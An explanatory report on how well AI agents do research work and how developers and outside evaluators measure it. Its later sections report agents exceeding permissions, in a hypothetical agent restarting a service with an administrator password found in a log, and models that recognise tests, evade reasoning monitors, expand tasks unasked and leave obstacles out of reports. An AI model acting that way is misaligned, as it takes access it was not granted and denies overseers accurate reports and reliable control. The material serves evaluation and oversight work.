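Research is a demanding test of an agent because it requires judging which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the authors may have favoured their own approach. Even so, they knew the problems well, and trouble with the code alone would have stopped the agents much earlier.

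In one of METR's November tests, language models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America explains why models may lag at such tasks compared with coding. Developers improve language models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy when a program can check the answer but much harder when success takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction.

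### What developers report

AI developers can observe agents doing their staff's work, which gives them evidence that outsiders lack. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own language models. It includes work done under human supervision, so it does not measure how much Claude did unattended.

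OpenAI's figures are also self-reported, but they are closer to a success rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the rise does not measure the improvement alone.

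Success varied widely between kinds of work:

| Task at OpenAI | Completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of language models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving language models | 25% |

The work is also expensive. In October, the median researcher's agents used about $2,400 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Researchers evidently find this worthwhile, since the median respondent in a survey of 101 of them said they would give up 40 per cent of their team for three months to keep their coding agents. Respondents still attributed most of the key ideas behind the newest language models to people.

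We can compare OpenAI's figures with METR's by fitting the same kind of curve to the two success rates, taking each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. This gives a time horizon of about 2 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and about 16 minutes at 80 per cent. Two points are too few for a reliable curve, but Naam's more detailed analysis also gives 16 minutes at 80 per cent, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks. His figure for Google is 9 minutes.

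Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80 per cent time horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while somebody who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. The exact ratio is also doubtful because it relies on using scores on Epoch's index to extrapolate METR's scale beyond the range where METR considers its measurements reliable. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to disappear entirely, and it supports Witkin's concern that tidy tasks overstate what agents can do in a real workplace.

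Outside evaluators can check some developers' claims, but the developers set the conditions. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Four METR researchers later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI development had become roughly twice as fast, as measured by scores on well-specified tests. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase. But Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a co-founder said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors.

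Outsiders therefore can't settle what caused the acceleration. METR concluded that extra computing power did not explain it, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR saw data that the economists did not. That is a reason to take its estimate seriously, but readers have to rely on its judgement. Faster progress on tests also does not show what share of the research could be done by agents without people.

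### Staying within authority

An agent can do well on every measure discussed so far and still exceed the authority it was given. Suppose the shop's agent needs approval to restart the service but, without getting it, restarts the service using an administrator's password it found in a log. Checkout works again within six minutes, so a test that checks only the result records a success.

Testers therefore have to check what else the agent did. They could report the share of runs in which it took at least one action outside its permissions. They would also need to report the success rate, because an agent that does nothing never exceeds its permissions.

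In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the system had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI treated staying within that scope as a requirement separate from capability.

By late November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new system performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most evaluations of alignment (acting as the developer and user intend), especially those involving agents' work. The comparison is with the system released in September, not the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it does not show how far OpenAI has corrected the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release.

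Two other findings make good test results harder to rely on. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was in a test, and an agent that can tell a test from real work may be more careful in the test. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, though monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

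Users' accounts are less systematic, but they concern real work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a system that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and says mission creep is common. For example, an agent told to restore checkout might go on to rewrite the payment code. If its permissions cover that code, it has broken no rule, but it has done something nobody asked for.

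OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In the shop, an agent might report that checkout is working without mentioning that one server failed to restart. The engineer would then go home without fixing it, and the next evening's traffic might overload the remaining servers.
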